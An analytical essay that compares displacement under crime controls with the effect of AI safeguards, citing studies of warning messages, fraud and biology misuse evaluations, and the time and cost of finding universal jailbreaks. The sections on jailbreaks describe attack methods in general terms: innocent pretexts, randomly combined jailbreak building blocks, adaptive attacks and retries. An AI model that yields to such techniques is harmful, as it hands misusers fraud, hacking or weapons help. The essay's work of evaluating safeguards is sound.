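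Even the fall in labs did not last nationally. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, counted more than 24,000 lab incidents (police finds of a lab, a dump site or equipment) in 2004, about 7,000 in 2007 and more than 15,000 in 2010. Officials blamed the rise on a simpler way of making small amounts and on organised groups of buyers who each bought the legal maximum at several shops. Electronic sales tracking could block one person from buying too much, but it could not stop a group whose members each stayed within the limit.

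Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. GAO estimated that Oregon's rate of lab incidents fell by more than 90% after adjusting for other factors. But neighbouring states without such a law also had falls of between 76% and 94% from 2005 to 2011, so some of Oregon's improvement may have had other causes. When police in Oregon could trace the pseudoephedrine they found at labs, it always came from another state. As with the old cars, there was still an unprotected supply, in this case across a state line.

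By 2025 the methamphetamine market showed few signs of shortage. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, cited average purity of 91% even among street-level dealers. A gram cost about $46, roughly half the price of a gram of cocaine. The industry had found ways to produce a cheap and very pure drug despite thirty years of controls. The controls may still have had some effect, since nobody knows what the market would have looked like without them.

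### Traffickers who recruited insiders

An organisation can use insiders to get past security measures, which a lone offender usually can't do. Cocaine traffickers, for example, used port employees to get past new security measures in Rotterdam. Some of those employees worked for government agencies, according to CREST, and some supplied information. A joyrider who meets a steering lock can't pay someone at the factory for a key.

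This is the only study in CREST's review that found a new type of offender taking over. CREST gives no figures for how much cocaine arrived before and after the changes. Recruiting staff is expensive and risky, since any of them might talk to the police, so the measures may have raised costs or reduced the flow even though trafficking continued.

### What makes offenders persist

The strength of a motive, on its own, predicts less than one might expect about who will find another way. Most people who would have used domestic gas to kill themselves did not switch to another method, though their wish to die must have been overwhelming. British joyriders probably had a much weaker motive, but many seem to have switched to another car because an unlocked one was parked nearby. Whether the motive lasts matters more, as with methamphetamine, where demand and the profits from supplying it returned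 every day.

Clarke and Weisburd's condition, how close the next-best option is, seems to explain more of the differences between the cases. Imported methamphetamine was the same drug at about the same price, so losing local labs made little difference to users. An old car was as good for joyriding as a new one. West German teenagers apparently found mopeds a tolerable substitute for cars, but once locks were everywhere, they could not easily switch from mopeds to cars. Whether offenders switch depends on how they see the alternatives, which outsiders can easily misjudge.

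Skill helps offenders overcome the obstacle itself, as it presumably did for professional car thieves, but they don't always need skill of their own. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes how malware distribution grew from the hobby of a few skilled people into an industry in which criminals sell each other services, so someone who can't write malware can buy it. The simpler way of making methamphetamine similarly let people with less equipment produce their own. A safeguard that relies on attackers being unskilled may therefore stop working even if attackers learn little.

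Organised offenders can divide up the work and survive individual losses. The groups that sent buyers to many shops got around a limit that would have stopped any one buyer. A market can adapt even if none of the original offenders do. When small labs closed, larger producers who had never depended on American pharmacies could sell more.

Offenders also need time to adapt, sometimes only months. Methamphetamine prices recovered in four months and lab incidents took about three years to start rising again, but West German car theft remained low for decades. Someone evaluating these measures early could have judged them all successful. Developers who test an AI safeguard in the week after its release face the same problem, particularly since attackers can share a new trick much faster than drug producers can set up a supply route.

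These conditions are hard to separate because organised offenders tend to have both more skill and better alternatives, and the cases differ in many other ways. Nobody has varied the conditions one at a time. They are only a rough guide to where displacement is likely, and my best guess is that the closeness of the substitute matters most.

### Do locks only keep honest people honest?

The common saying that locks only keep honest people honest makes more sense as a claim that obstacles stop only people with a passing temptation, since honest people wouldn't steal anyway.

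The later British car data fit this fairly well, as does the disappearance of many small methamphetamine labs. But in other cases locks do more than the saying implies. Hijackers were among the most determined offenders, but metal detectors reduced hijackings. The 1995 shortage also cut methamphetamine use for months among people who badly wanted the drug. An obstacle can block a determined person's preferred method, or delay them, even if they don't give up their goal.

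Locks are also less effective than the saying suggests. In Britain in 1973, they had not stopped even casual car thieves, because too many cars didn't have them. Whether a casual offender gives up depends partly on what other targets are nearby.

Its biggest omission is the effect of safeguards on legitimate users. The pseudoephedrine rules also applied to people who just had a blocked nose. In Mississippi, sales and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine products fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, after the state began to require prescriptions. The drop doesn't measure how many patients went without, because some of the missing purchases must have been for drug production and some customers went to neighbouring states. GAO could not calculate the cost to consumers because nobody had collected data on what they spent to get a prescription.

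After a 2006 federal law moved pseudoephedrine behind pharmacy counters, many buyers across the country chose products with a different ingredient, phenylephrine, which were easier to get because they were sold on the open shelves. Fortune (2023) reported that pseudoephedrine products had about a fifth of the $2.2 billion market for oral decongestants and phenylephrine products had the rest.

Phenylephrine tablets don't appear to work. In 2023 a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 16 to 0 that the evidence did not support the standard oral dose as a nasal decongestant. The consumer group CSPI (2025) cites FDA figures showing that American shops sold 242 million packages containing oral phenylephrine in 2022, for $1.76 billion. Not all of that sum can be counted as a cost of the pseudoephedrine rules, because some of the products contain other medicines that do work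 and some customers would have bought phenylephrine anyway. But the rules made the effective drug harder to buy than the ineffective one for millions of people who had no interest in making methamphetamine.

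## Do refusals and warnings stop casual and unskilled misusers?

AI developers can rarely see whether a refused user drops the idea, but researchers have studied a similar situation on websites that warn people who look for sexual images of children. The offence is very different from writing ransomware, but in both cases a message interrupts a person who asks for something on impulse.

### A fake advertisement on a fitness site

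Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, tested warnings with a honeypot, a website that looks real but exists to observe its visitors. Their honeypot was GetFit, a men's fitness site advertised on social media to Australian men aged 18 to 30. It carried a fake advert for "barely legal" pornography, whose performers are adults but may look younger. The researchers used this in place of images of child abuse for legal and ethical reasons.

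A computer randomly divided the 419 people who clicked on the advert into five groups. One group went straight to the front page of the fake pornography site, and the others first saw one of four full-screen warnings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime prevention programmes, reports that 73% of the unwarned group tried to enter the site. In the group warned that the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest, 48% tried.

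A second trial, reported in Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, tested behaviour closer to a crime. Its advert offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and named Australia's online safety regulator as its source. Some people also saw a short animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested.

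| Group | People | Reached the front page | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 (94%) | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 (55%) | 76 (43%) |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 (47%) | 94 (38%) |

The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant. Across both, 40% of warned people tried to enter, compared with 60% of those who got no warning. So in both trials, a warning about the law deterred about a third of the people who would otherwise have gone in.

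About 79% of the people who clicked past the warning went on to try to enter, compared with 64% of the unwarned people who reached the same page. This difference would be expected if the warning mainly deterred people with a weak interest. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) describes another trial, with 474 men, in which some warnings had a therapeutic theme instead of a threatening one. Both kinds dissuaded some men, according to *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

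These are strong designs because the participants did not know they were being observed and were randomly assigned to see a warning or not. But the control groups saw no message at all, so part of the effect may have come from having to click through an extra screen. The researchers also knew almost nothing about the participants and could not track them on other sites. Most visitors had come for fitness advice, so they lost very little by giving up on an advert.

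Many people give up without being stopped. In the second trial's control group, four in ten turned back with no warning. Counting every warned person who turned back as a success would credit the warnings with stopping 60% of people, when they changed the behaviour of about 20%.

### Searches on a pornography site

The evaluation of reThink, a project on Pornhub in the UK, has this problem on a much larger scale. From February 2021, anyone who used a search term associated with child abuse images saw a warning that such material is illegal. In March 2022 the project added a scripted chatbot that directed people to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service.

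*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers about 2.18 million sessions that triggered at least one warning in the year to April 2023. Almost 82% triggered only one, and the researchers called these the "desist" group. In a "persist" group of 5,637 sessions (about 0.3%), repeated warnings seemed to make no difference. In the remaining sessions, roughly 389,000 (18%), someone searched again for material that triggered a warning but did not keep going for long.

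The 82% is not the share of people whom the warning stopped, because the researchers had no data from before the warning existed and could not tell how many people would have made only one such search anyway. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, and some people may have stopped because they noticed that the site did not have what they wanted. The figure also counts sessions rather than people. Each session was tied to a cookie in one browser, which could last for weeks, so someone who came back on another device or in a private window would count as new.

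A better test came when the operator switched the chatbot off for four weeks in July 2023. The evaluation compares three Julys:

| Period | Measures in place | Searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, with chatbot off | 0.088% |

The rate was lowest when the chatbot was running, which suggests that it helped. But the operator had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before July 2023, and a year is long enough for the site's users to change too. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of the warning itself, which was there throughout.

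Few people accepted the offer of help. The project displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and 68 calls or chats that staff could trace to the project. Some callers feared that the police were coming. Others wanted technical support to remove the warning so that they could carry on.

Most people stayed on Pornhub and watched legal videos instead, which would count as benign displacement. But the researchers acknowledge that some may have looked for the same material on another site, which their data could not show.

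### Searches on Google and the dark web

Google has shown a warning above the results of such searches since 2013. In February 2025 it changed the message in several countries. The old version mainly gave instructions for reporting abuse images, while the new one emphasised the consequences of looking for them and linked to confidential help. Three of the researchers who evaluated the change, including Umbach, work for Google.

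Umbach and colleagues compared nine countries that got the new message with five countries where Google showed no such message. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in countries with the new message) - (change in comparison countries)

Any other factor that raises or lowers searches equally in both groups cancels out. The new message reduced the share of sessions with a second such search by an estimated 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). The estimate was 5.6 points when the analysis used only European countries.

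These numbers are smaller than those from the fitness site, but they measure something different. The 3.8 points are the gain from replacing an older warning with a better one, on top of whatever the older one had achieved. Google also filtered the results in both periods, so neither warning had to stop people from finding the material by itself. People clicked a link to a help service in 0.73% of sessions.

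The response was larger on Ahmia, a search engine for dark web sites on Tor. Tor is a network that hides its users' identities, so Ahmia's users have already gone to some trouble to stay anonymous. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports that Ahmia blocked more than 3 million searches for abuse material over 140 days in 2025, about 16% of all searches. Each blocked search produced a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme, and 12% of the warnings led to a click.

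Wording also mattered in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026), a randomized experiment in which every message with real content got more clicks than a neutral one. Across the site, the click rate rose from 8.73% before the experiment to 15.67% during it.

People on the dark web did not appear harder to reach than people on Google. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because one counts warnings and the other counts sessions, and because Google's filter also catches people looking for news about abuse cases. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that everyone who takes precautions is beyond persuasion. Anonymity may make it easier to ask for help as well as to offend. But a click on a help link does not prove that someone stopped, and some people presumably clicked out of curiosity.

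### What AI models gave would-be fraudsters

A search engine can block a list of terms, but an AI model has to judge a conversation in which each question may sound reasonable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined how well models judge such conversations about fraud. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts for three crimes with advice from law enforcement and policy experts: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to trick staff into sending money.

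Each script had twelve prompts that followed a crime from planning to expansion. The researchers ran them on 14 models, producing 20,088 test results. A further model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from 1 to 6 for actionability, which means how ready they were to use:

- 1 was a refusal or no response
- 2 was generic information
- 3 was a draft that still needed work
- 4 was material that a criminal could use immediately
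- 5 and 6 were tools that could carry out tasks with some or little human direction

Overall, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. For the two models modified to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or more. The 5.6% figure includes these two models, so the rate for models with safeguards must be a little lower.

Capability does not explain this gap. The most helpful model on this measure was a version of Llama 3.1 with its safeguards removed and only 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. On prompts that hid their criminal purpose, its average predicted score was 3.26, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45. The study did not test the same model with and without its safeguards, so other differences between the models may have contributed. But it is hard to see why a small, old model would write better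 scams unless safeguards were limiting the others.

The gap was narrower for information than for finished material. On a second scale, which measured whether an answer went beyond what a web search would provide, 10.7% of the stripped models' answers scored 4 or more, compared with 7.5% of answers overall. The safeguards seem to have done more to stop models from writing scams than from explaining how they work.

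### A more innocent way of asking

Mai and colleagues wrote two versions of every script. One stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as research or education. The innocent-sounding version raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 points for information. It helped on every model they tested.

Hiding the purpose made the most difference for identity theft, which involved more technical questions. Models nearly always refused when the purpose was explicit, and the average actionability score rose from 1.17 to 1.89 when it was hidden. The difference was smaller for the romance and chief executive scams. Models were somewhat more likely to help with these even when the purpose was explicit, because a message that builds trust with a stranger looks much the same whether or not the writer is a criminal.

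This matters for casual misusers because a false pretext takes no technical skill. The pupil who says he wants to knock the school website offline will probably get a refusal, but one who calls it homework may get further. How many casual misusers do this is unknown. The pretext also had limited value, since Claude Sonnet 4's average score rose only from 1.25 to 2.03, which is still only generic information.

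The researchers also inserted ready-made jailbreaks into the models' standing instructions, as an amateur might, but these made no measurable difference. Some of them were jailbreaks that anyone could find online. Starting again might work better, since the same request could sometimes get a different result. In one case a model refused a request, with a note that the conversation looked malicious, but answered it with technical details in another run.

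The study's design limits what can be concluded from the low scores. The script used fixed prompts, so it could not adapt to a refusal as a person would. The study did not test expert jailbreaks, which take more effort but probably work better. It also did not run web searches for comparison, relying instead on experts to judge what a search would find. It tested only text, while much reported AI fraud uses fake images or video. The study is good evidence that ordinary safeguards withhold ready-made material from people who ask plainly, but weaker evidence of how much fraud that prevents.

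### Novices who rarely mentioned safeguards

A biology study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio seems to point the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biology experience a range of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Some had access to several leading AI models, while others could use only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

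The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. This appears to be an odds ratio, since its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. Novices with AI also did better than experts, who could use the internet but not AI, on three of the four tests with expert results. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the multiple-choice tests.

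The claim that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting round safeguards is weaker evidence against safeguards than it seems, because the researchers did not ask about this. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone, guided by suggested questions. One question was about when the AI had been "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", but none mentioned refusals or safeguards. Another AI model then read the notes and marked those that described struggling with safety filters. It found this for 10.4% of participants, and the 89.6% is everyone else.

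So the figure counts people who did not bring the subject up. Some may have got round safeguards easily, while others may never have triggered one or may have had a refusal they did not think worth mentioning. The body of the paper more accurately describes the result as no indication of difficulty, but then concludes that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" misuse in realistic situations, a claim the notes cannot support.

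The denominator is also unclear. The percentages for people with AI all match whole numbers out of 77 (10.4% is 8 out of 77), but the study had only 57 participants, and not all of them used AI. The researchers may have counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each type of task. A separate code labelled "LLM refusal" is hard to interpret, because the codebook does not define it and it appears in the notes of 22% of the control group, who had no AI models to use.

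### Why the novices were not typical misusers

The participants were novices in biology but not necessarily in AI. Some had experience testing models or writing prompts, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues say that they included expert red teamers, who look for weaknesses in AI systems for a living. A casual misuser might lack skill in both biology and AI.

The tasks probably also triggered fewer refusals than an actual plot would. Many were exam-style questions about laboratory methods or faults in an experiment. Honest biologists ask these too, so a safeguard that refused them all would hinder many scientists. The researchers assigned the questions and paid participants by the hour, so nobody had to devise a harmful plan or worry about getting caught.

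Participants could also choose between models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and try another if one refused. Real misusers can do the same, but the study therefore measured the least restrictive model available for each question rather than the typical one.

The most sensitive task involved planning the construction of a virus. When the researchers gave it to four models without any human help, two refused most or all of the prompts. It was also the only set of tasks on which novices with AI did no better than novices without it, scoring 53% against 58%. Refusals might have contributed to this, but the researchers think a more likely explanation is that they gave everyone a scientific paper that already contained much of what people needed to know.

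Finally, the study cannot show how newer safeguards would have performed, because its models date from mid-2025, before Anthropic put stricter classifiers on Fable 5 in 2026. Claude Opus 4, which had a stricter safety designation than Anthropic's earlier models, became available only halfway through the study, and 11% of participants used it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter misusers better than refusals, because a determined person can easily recognise a refusal and look elsewhere. The idea makes some sense, but their experiment did not compare the two. The system would also give false information to any honest scientist it wrongly flagged as an attacker, and that scientist would have no reason to appeal or ask another model.

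Even with good answers from a chatbot, novices may not be able to do anything dangerous. In a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices attempted practical biology tasks that together made up a longer workflow. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. That is about four people versus five, too few to show that either group did better. The result suggests that the obstacle for most novices was the laboratory work, which no chatbot could do for them. A safeguard on the chatbot would have prevented little harm in this group, though it might matter more for someone who already has practical skills.

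### Being refused and giving up

Neither of the text-based AI studies was designed to measure whether people give up. Mai and colleagues' scripts sent all twelve prompts whatever the model replied, and the biology novices were paid to continue until they ran out of time or stopped making progress. These designs are reasonable for measuring what a model will provide, but they can't show whether casual misusers would decide to give up, which is the decision that matters most with this group.

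The warning studies did observe that decision, but only briefly, by recording whether someone clicked "enter" or repeated a search in the same session. A person who tried again the next day or on a different website would usually look the same as one who had lost interest for good.

Protect Children came closer to asking what people did afterwards when it surveyed more than 6,000 people who search for child abuse material. Of those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and about three quarters said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. Those who reflected did not necessarily stop, and respondents may have described their behaviour too favourably. The sample also consisted of people who were still searching, so the survey would have missed anyone who stopped completely after their first warning and could understate how well warnings work.

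The best current estimate, from the fitness site, is that a message can turn away about a third of the casual offenders who would otherwise have gone ahead. Applying that number directly to AI would be risky. The messages in those trials mentioned crime or arrest, whereas a model can refuse a request without suggesting that the user faces any risk. A refused user can also reword the request within seconds. On the other hand, anyone could dismiss the warnings with a click, while an AI refusal withholds the answer, so a casual misuser has to think of a pretext or find another model, which takes more effort than clicking "enter".

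## What does it cost a determined attacker to get past a safeguard?

A determined attacker will try to get around a refusal, so what matters is how difficult and risky that is. Finding a jailbreak is only the first difficulty. The attacker also needs the skill to use what the model provides, may get worse answers, may have to start again when the developer fixes the weakness, and could get caught. Researchers have mostly measured how hard jailbreaks are to find, probably because that is the easiest part to measure.

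### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each model answer requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. But the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

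UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) called this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but one test on each of two models is weak evidence for that figure. The testers also found and applied an already public weakness on the first model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second, so the comparison partly reflects the difference in tasks. If the seven-hour jailbreak leaked and the developer did not fix it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

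Protection also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the red team he leads at the institute needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute thinks this is mainly because developers put more work into some areas than others. Topics with few harmless uses are also easier to block without hindering honest users. More capable models were not much harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

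In newer tests on hacking, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours.

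Safeguards may still have improved since 2025, even though these times are close to the seven hours measured then. The earlier test covered biology, which developers had defended most heavily. Unlike a real attacker, the GPT-5.6 testers also knew the exact wording of the rules and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

All these figures are for experts. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Experts' advantage over novices may shrink, because the institute announced in February 2026 that it could automate the search for universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems.

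### $58, $278 and more than $14,000

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, measured the dollar cost of searching for universal jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team tried the candidates on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. After two rounds of screening, a candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

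| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Average cost to find one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

In the random search, the team spent an average of roughly $3,700 per jailbreak found on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skill made a large difference on both models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random candidates worked, compared with 77% of the expert's, so the expert would usually need only one or two tries.

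An attacker needs just one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled what a single attacker would spend:

cost ≈ price per query × candidates tried × queries per candidate

The cost estimate assumes that the attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. It also adjusts for nearly identical jailbreaks. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain, except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

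The estimated cost of an attack on one model in one domain can vary 40-fold depending on the method used to calculate it. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24, while the modelled attacker would spend $206, or $954 without the quick first check. The ranking of the models is the same under all these methods. The launch statement also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, which conflicts with the biology result.

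The $14,000 figure is a minimum, not a measured cost, because none of the random candidates succeeded. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 divided by 1,000) at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 330 candidates on average, so Timm and colleagues put the cost at $14,200 or more. They give the same minimum wherever random search found nothing, including for biology requests to Grok 4.5. The figure therefore mostly reflects the size of the test. If 10,000 candidates had failed, the same formula would have given a minimum about ten times as high.

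### Why it is not a market price

FAR.AI warns in its launch statement that its figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market". A market price would depend on what buyers expected to gain and how many sellers there were, and a seller could sell the same jailbreak many times. The figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the attacker's time and any accounts lost to bans.

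For the strongest models, though, $14,000 could also be too high, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that both models resisted most attacks, but that most of the successful ones were adaptive.

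All of FAR.AI's candidates failed against GPT-5.5, but the UK institute had broken it in six hours. An expert would have to charge more than $2,300 an hour for six hours of work to cost $14,000. The two teams may not have faced the same safeguards, because OpenAI updated them after the institute's test. Even so, a model can pass every test on the leaderboard and still be broken by a skilled person within a day.

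Whether $14,000 is too much also depends on who is paying. A curious teenager will not spend that much, and probably would not spend $58 and several evenings building the tools either. But if someone posts a working jailbreak online, the teenager can use it for free.

A criminal group could treat $14,000 as a business expense if it expected to extort more than that from one victim. But the group might spend the money without finding a jailbreak, or find one that is fixed before the group earns anything from it.

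A sum of $14,200 is trivial for a state, and skilled staff and secrecy are probably scarcer than money. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations. Spread over that many targets, $14,200 would come to less than $500 each.

What it takes to get past a safeguard therefore matters most to determined people with little money or skill. Besides the most catastrophic attacks, OpenAI's cyber safeguards are meant to stop a similar group, moderately skilled individuals and small teams with few resources, from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets.

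### Getting answers worth using

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks cut a model's usefulness by up to 91%, and that the loss was no smaller for more capable models.

Jailbreaks no longer seem to make the strongest models much less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions mostly about biology. On average, the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 also did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker may still get more from a jailbroken strong model than from a weaker one.

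Longer tasks might be different. In a preliminary test where the model acted as an agent, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40%. But when OpenAI turned off blocking on GPT-5.6 to test the best universal jailbreak from its automated search, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. These studies used different models and jailbreaks, so they don't contradict each other, but developers can't rely on jailbreaks making answers bad enough to deter attackers.

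Unreliable access may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that an attack would take far more work if each exchange needed a separate jailbreak. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks.

Even a universal jailbreak can fail often enough to hinder an attacker who needs several answers. If a plan needs ten answers and each request has an independent 75% chance of getting through, the chance that all ten work the first time is about 6% (0.75^10). Retrying each failed request once raises the chance to about 52%, but adds two or three suspicious requests on average. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a request that fails once may keep failing.

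The attacker must then be able to use the answers. FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and the UK institute cautions that when a model complies with a request, this does not show whether a novice could follow what it provides. According to OpenAI, even mid-tier states and established criminal groups lack some of the skills, staff, hardware or money they would need for the most destructive cyberattacks. A jailbreak helps an attacker who lacks skills more than one who lacks hardware.

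### Starting again after a fix

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a powerful AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found initially let the model solve 10% of the hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that jailbreak let the model solve none.

An attacker in that position loses the jailbreak but keeps what they learned from making it, so the next one probably takes less effort. OpenAI notes that many of its outside testers build up their knowledge from one model to the next, and attackers presumably do the same. Timm and colleagues adapted the ideas behind jailbreaks from the internet rather than copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. This worked well on two of the four models.

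OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the UK institute had reported on GPT-5.6, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. It could not confirm how well OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5 worked.

Fixes also inconvenience honest users. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, US government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

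### Who gets caught

Searching for a jailbreak can attract the provider's attention because it can take so many prompts. FAR.AI's tests took several hundred thousand. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says the UK institute's team sent thousands of automated prompts to one model before it provided a recipe for a lethal mixture. A customer who sent that many from an ordinary account could easily lose it. OpenAI says that repeated attempts at prohibited work can lead to stricter blocking, suspension or a ban.

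Guru and colleagues analysed what some attackers did with 832 accounts before Anthropic banned them. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, and 84% used it to help avoid detection or get around security measures. Most of this was preparation. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to spread through a network they had already entered, and their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

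The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards riskier work, and they found more people with low or moderate skill using Claude during live attacks. They also accept that Anthropic getting better at detecting dangerous accounts may explain part of the rise.

The sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never noticed. It is also biased because Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to classify what the person had done. This would tend to exclude anyone who gave up after a refusal, since they would have done too little to classify. The accounts therefore can't show what proportion of attackers Anthropic catches, or whether the ones it catches are typical.

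A ban may also come too late. When Anthropic detected the espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, it immediately began investigating and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. The bans presumably limited the damage, but the attackers had already got into some of their targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions.

More recent cases hint that stronger safeguards might help. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* covers a September 2026 threat report on activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it concerned illicitly copying a model's abilities. Attackers may have found these models too hard to use, but Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so there was much less time to misuse it.

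### What friction buys

The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can prepare and defenders can use the same abilities for defence. If a new model can find software flaws, for example, a few months' delay gives companies time to find and patch the flaws in their own software.

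OpenAI expects an individual attacker trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down even if some answers got through. This is plausible, but OpenAI presents it as a hypothesis and has not tested it on real attackers.

David Stiefel makes a third argument, based on detection, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026). He finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse described in its September report and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. Detection is an advantage of hosted models, but a company can only report the misuse it notices. Even if it stops every case it reports, readers learn little about how often misuse succeeds.

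The main objection is that only the first attacker has to pay. If someone spends $14,200 finding a jailbreak and a thousand people use it, the cost per person is about $14, and if the finder posts it for free, everyone else pays nothing. In the institute's 10-minute test, for example, the testers used a weakness that other people had already made public.

But sharing a jailbreak also makes it easier for the developer to find and block. An attacker who keeps it secret lowers that risk but has to do all the work alone. Small private groups could avoid some of this trade-off by splitting the work without publishing anything. People who pick up a free jailbreak must also check that it works, because public claims are not always reliable. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic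 Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

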